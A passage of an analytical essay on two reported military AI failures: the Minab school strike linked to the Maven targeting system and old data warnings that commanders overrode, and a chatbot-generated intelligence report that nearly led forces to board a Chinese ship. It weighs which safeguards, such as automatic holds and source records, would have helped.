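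Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day with the help of Claude, or one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each for half an hour would have taken 500 hours of work, or about 21 people on duty at all times. That much review was feasible for a military with so many Maven users, and staff could have reviewed fixed buildings before the war.

Commanders could also have kept up the pace by changing the order of the strikes. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 targets had warnings about old data. Forces could have started with the other 700 while 20 analysts rechecked the 300. At half an hour per target, the rechecks would have taken seven and a half hours. Some of the 300 might have been urgent, such as missile launchers, but a building that had stood beside the base for years probably wasn't. The pace therefore explains the pressure on commanders but doesn't show that they had to ignore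 the warnings.

Staff cuts may also have contributed. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as causes. The headline goes further than this evidence, because AI is only one of the four causes. Erfan, whose newsletter openly opposes the administration, also describes the Pentagon's civilian-protection office as "gutted."

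### Maven's disputed role

Officials initially played down AI's role. In a March article in The New York Times (2026), they said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common kind of human error in war. Semafor's sources also blamed people. But in September, officials cited by Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI among the causes.

Both explanations could be true. Staff may have assumed that the software, or a colleague who used it, had checked the record, which would be a human error that the design made more likely. AI may also have played no part in choosing the school. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, people familiar with the inquiry said the mistake probably came from the target list. The list may have included the building before Maven processed it.

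Klare reports that senior officials have said Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign. Their statements don't establish whether Maven nominated the school, ranked it or only displayed it, or whether Claude handled the school's record at all. The answer affects which remedy would work. A model that recognizes schools more accurately would have helped only if someone had run it on a recent image of the site and acted on the result.

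### The unpublished inquiry

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Cohen reports that within a week analysts had completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, the standard review of a strike's effects, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. By early July, according to Cohen, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts typically examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

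A general from outside Central Command led a separate investigation and submitted an initial report in April. Central Command kept the report and let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved in the strike. Cohen's sources said omitting the third stage was unprecedented for such a notable strike. They attributed the omission partly to fear of another embarrassing leak like that of a similar DIA analysis, which had contradicted President Trump's claims about the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

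Another US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. The official attributed the later delay to several layers of mistakes that went back years. That plausibly explains a slow final report, but it is a weak reason for restricting the interviews, because commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the lessons.

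Lawmakers demanded on July 13 that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump said that week that he didn't think "there can be a conclusive report." The Pentagon had still not released the investigation in late September.

### The false report on a Chinese ship

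CNN published the ship story on September 18 in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Several other outlets retold it with small differences, but all rely on CNN's four anonymous sources, so they don't confirm one another.

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and produced a finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it is unclear whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

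The report's format probably contributed heavily to the failure. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A commander reading such a product normally assumes that trained people have weighed the sources, but here the chatbot had done much of that work.

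Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered that AI had been used and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

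CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't check how wrong the report was. It is also unclear what prompted the closer look. The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst with finding the error, but the other accounts credit officials and mention such an analyst only as the person who had used the chatbot. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

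It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made up its conclusion. Other accounts say only that it misidentified the material. These errors need different checks. A reviewer can catch an invented finding by looking for the passage that supposedly supports it. But if the chatbot mistakes an ordinary industrial part for a nuclear one, the passage exists, and the reviewer needs an expert who knows what the part is for.

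### Both cases against the design steps

The table compares the two events with the safeguards designed for Lantern, the fictional port-defense system. The Minab entries depend on the anonymous accounts of the bypassed warnings being accurate.

| Design step | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | The target stayed eligible for a strike although its data was old | Forces prepared to board, which they could still call off |
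| Threshold | An outdated label was enough for a strike | One report was enough to launch aircraft, and nearly enough to board |
| Human review | Reviewers apparently relied on the old record | The analyst missed the error, but officials caught it later |
| Override | Commanders overrode the warnings and went ahead | Officials stopped the operation |
| Monitoring | The software warned that the data was old | No known monitor |
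| Shutdown | No known hold on similar targets after the strike | No known limit on the chatbot afterward |

The safeguard missing at Minab was an automatic hold. The software reportedly detected the problem, but its warning did not stop the strike. Lantern's rules would have held the target until an analyst confirmed it. Wanting to move faster would not have been grounds to lift the hold, because it provides no evidence about the building.

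The Minab strike went through human review, but the review failed, probably because the reviewers lacked independent evidence. A recent image would have helped more than any number of additional approvals. No publicly known part of the approval process reduced the harm.

The missing safeguard in the ship case was a record of where the claim came from. The report could have opened with a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had checked this against the manifest. The first reader would then have known what to check. CNN's sources said no joint standard exists for catching AI mistakes of this kind.

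A rough calculation shows why the report alone could not justify boarding. Suppose that one in 10,000 such ships carries nuclear weapons components, and that a chatbot is 50 times as likely to report them on a ship that carries them as on one that doesn't. The report then raises the probability to about 0.5 percent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to only 20 percent. Such a report is a good reason to read the manifest and follow the ship, but boarding it would require far more evidence. The real figures are unknown, and a commander might accept a lower probability because the cargo would be so dangerous. Even then, checking the manifest first would do little harm as long as the ship stayed within reach.

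The closer look at the evidence prevented the harm because the preparations were reversible and the officials went back to the underlying intelligence instead of rereading the summary. But nothing suggests that a rule required this check, and CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. If a last-minute check has a 90 percent chance of catching each false report, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten false reports will get through. The military needs to find these errors before the aircraft take off, and to count them to reveal any pattern.

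### What the changes to Maven fix

After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's report describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near targets. It has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

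These changes address two of the missed chances. Public sources already showed a school in Minab, so comparing the target with them would probably have raised a flag. A refreshed review could have included the recent image that reviewers apparently lacked. Open sources also provide a more independent check than querying the military's databases again.

The changes do less to stop commanders from bypassing warnings. The platform reportedly had alerts for old data in February, and commanders ignored them. If the new flags are also only advisory, a commander in a hurry can ignore them too. Bloomberg's description, as summarized, mentions no automatic hold, and Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not remove targets by itself. Keeping that decision with people is reasonable, and a hold would still do so, because it would only delay the strike until someone had checked.

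The number of flags could also become a problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets are civilian sites, and the new checks flag 90 percent of those and 20 percent of the valid targets. Analysts receive 207 flags, only 9 of them for civilian sites. Checking them all at half an hour each takes about 104 hours, so five analysts on duty around the clock could finish within a day. If the analysts recognize eight of the nine, two civilian sites remain on the list: the one they misjudged and the one that was never flagged. If commanders dismiss the flags because most are false, all ten remain.

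Maven's own judgment about a building should therefore be able to raise a doubt about a target, but it should not cancel a warning about old data until tests show how often Maven mistakes a school for a military building. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The current version may be much better, and judging a building's use is a different task.

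The largest remaining gap is that Maven cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. Suppose an analyst sees a flag, confirms that the building is a school and takes it off today's list. The database still labels it a military site, so the same building may appear on next month's list, or in another system without Maven's new checks. The next analyst has to catch the same error. If each analyst catches it 95 percent of the time, the chance that the school stays on at least one of ten lists is about 40 percent.

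Lantern could handle this by keeping its own list of confirmed corrections and blocking any nomination that matches one. It should match nominations to corrections by location, because a duplicate record might have a different name or number. It should also send each correction to the agency that owns the record, with a deadline and a named person responsible for the reply. The military's no-strike list could serve the same purpose if analysts can add a school within minutes and every targeting system checks the list before a strike.

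None of this would have prevented the false report about the ship, because the analyst used a chatbot and, as far as is known, not Maven. Different parts of the military and the intelligence community use different AI tools under different safety standards, according to officials cited by The Jerusalem Post. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth set out a strategy to give leading AI models to the department's three million personnel at all classification levels. A check built into one platform can't cover all of these tools. Whichever tool an analyst uses, the command that receives the report could require that, before anyone acts on a claim that could lead to force, a second person open the original source and confirm that it supports the claim.
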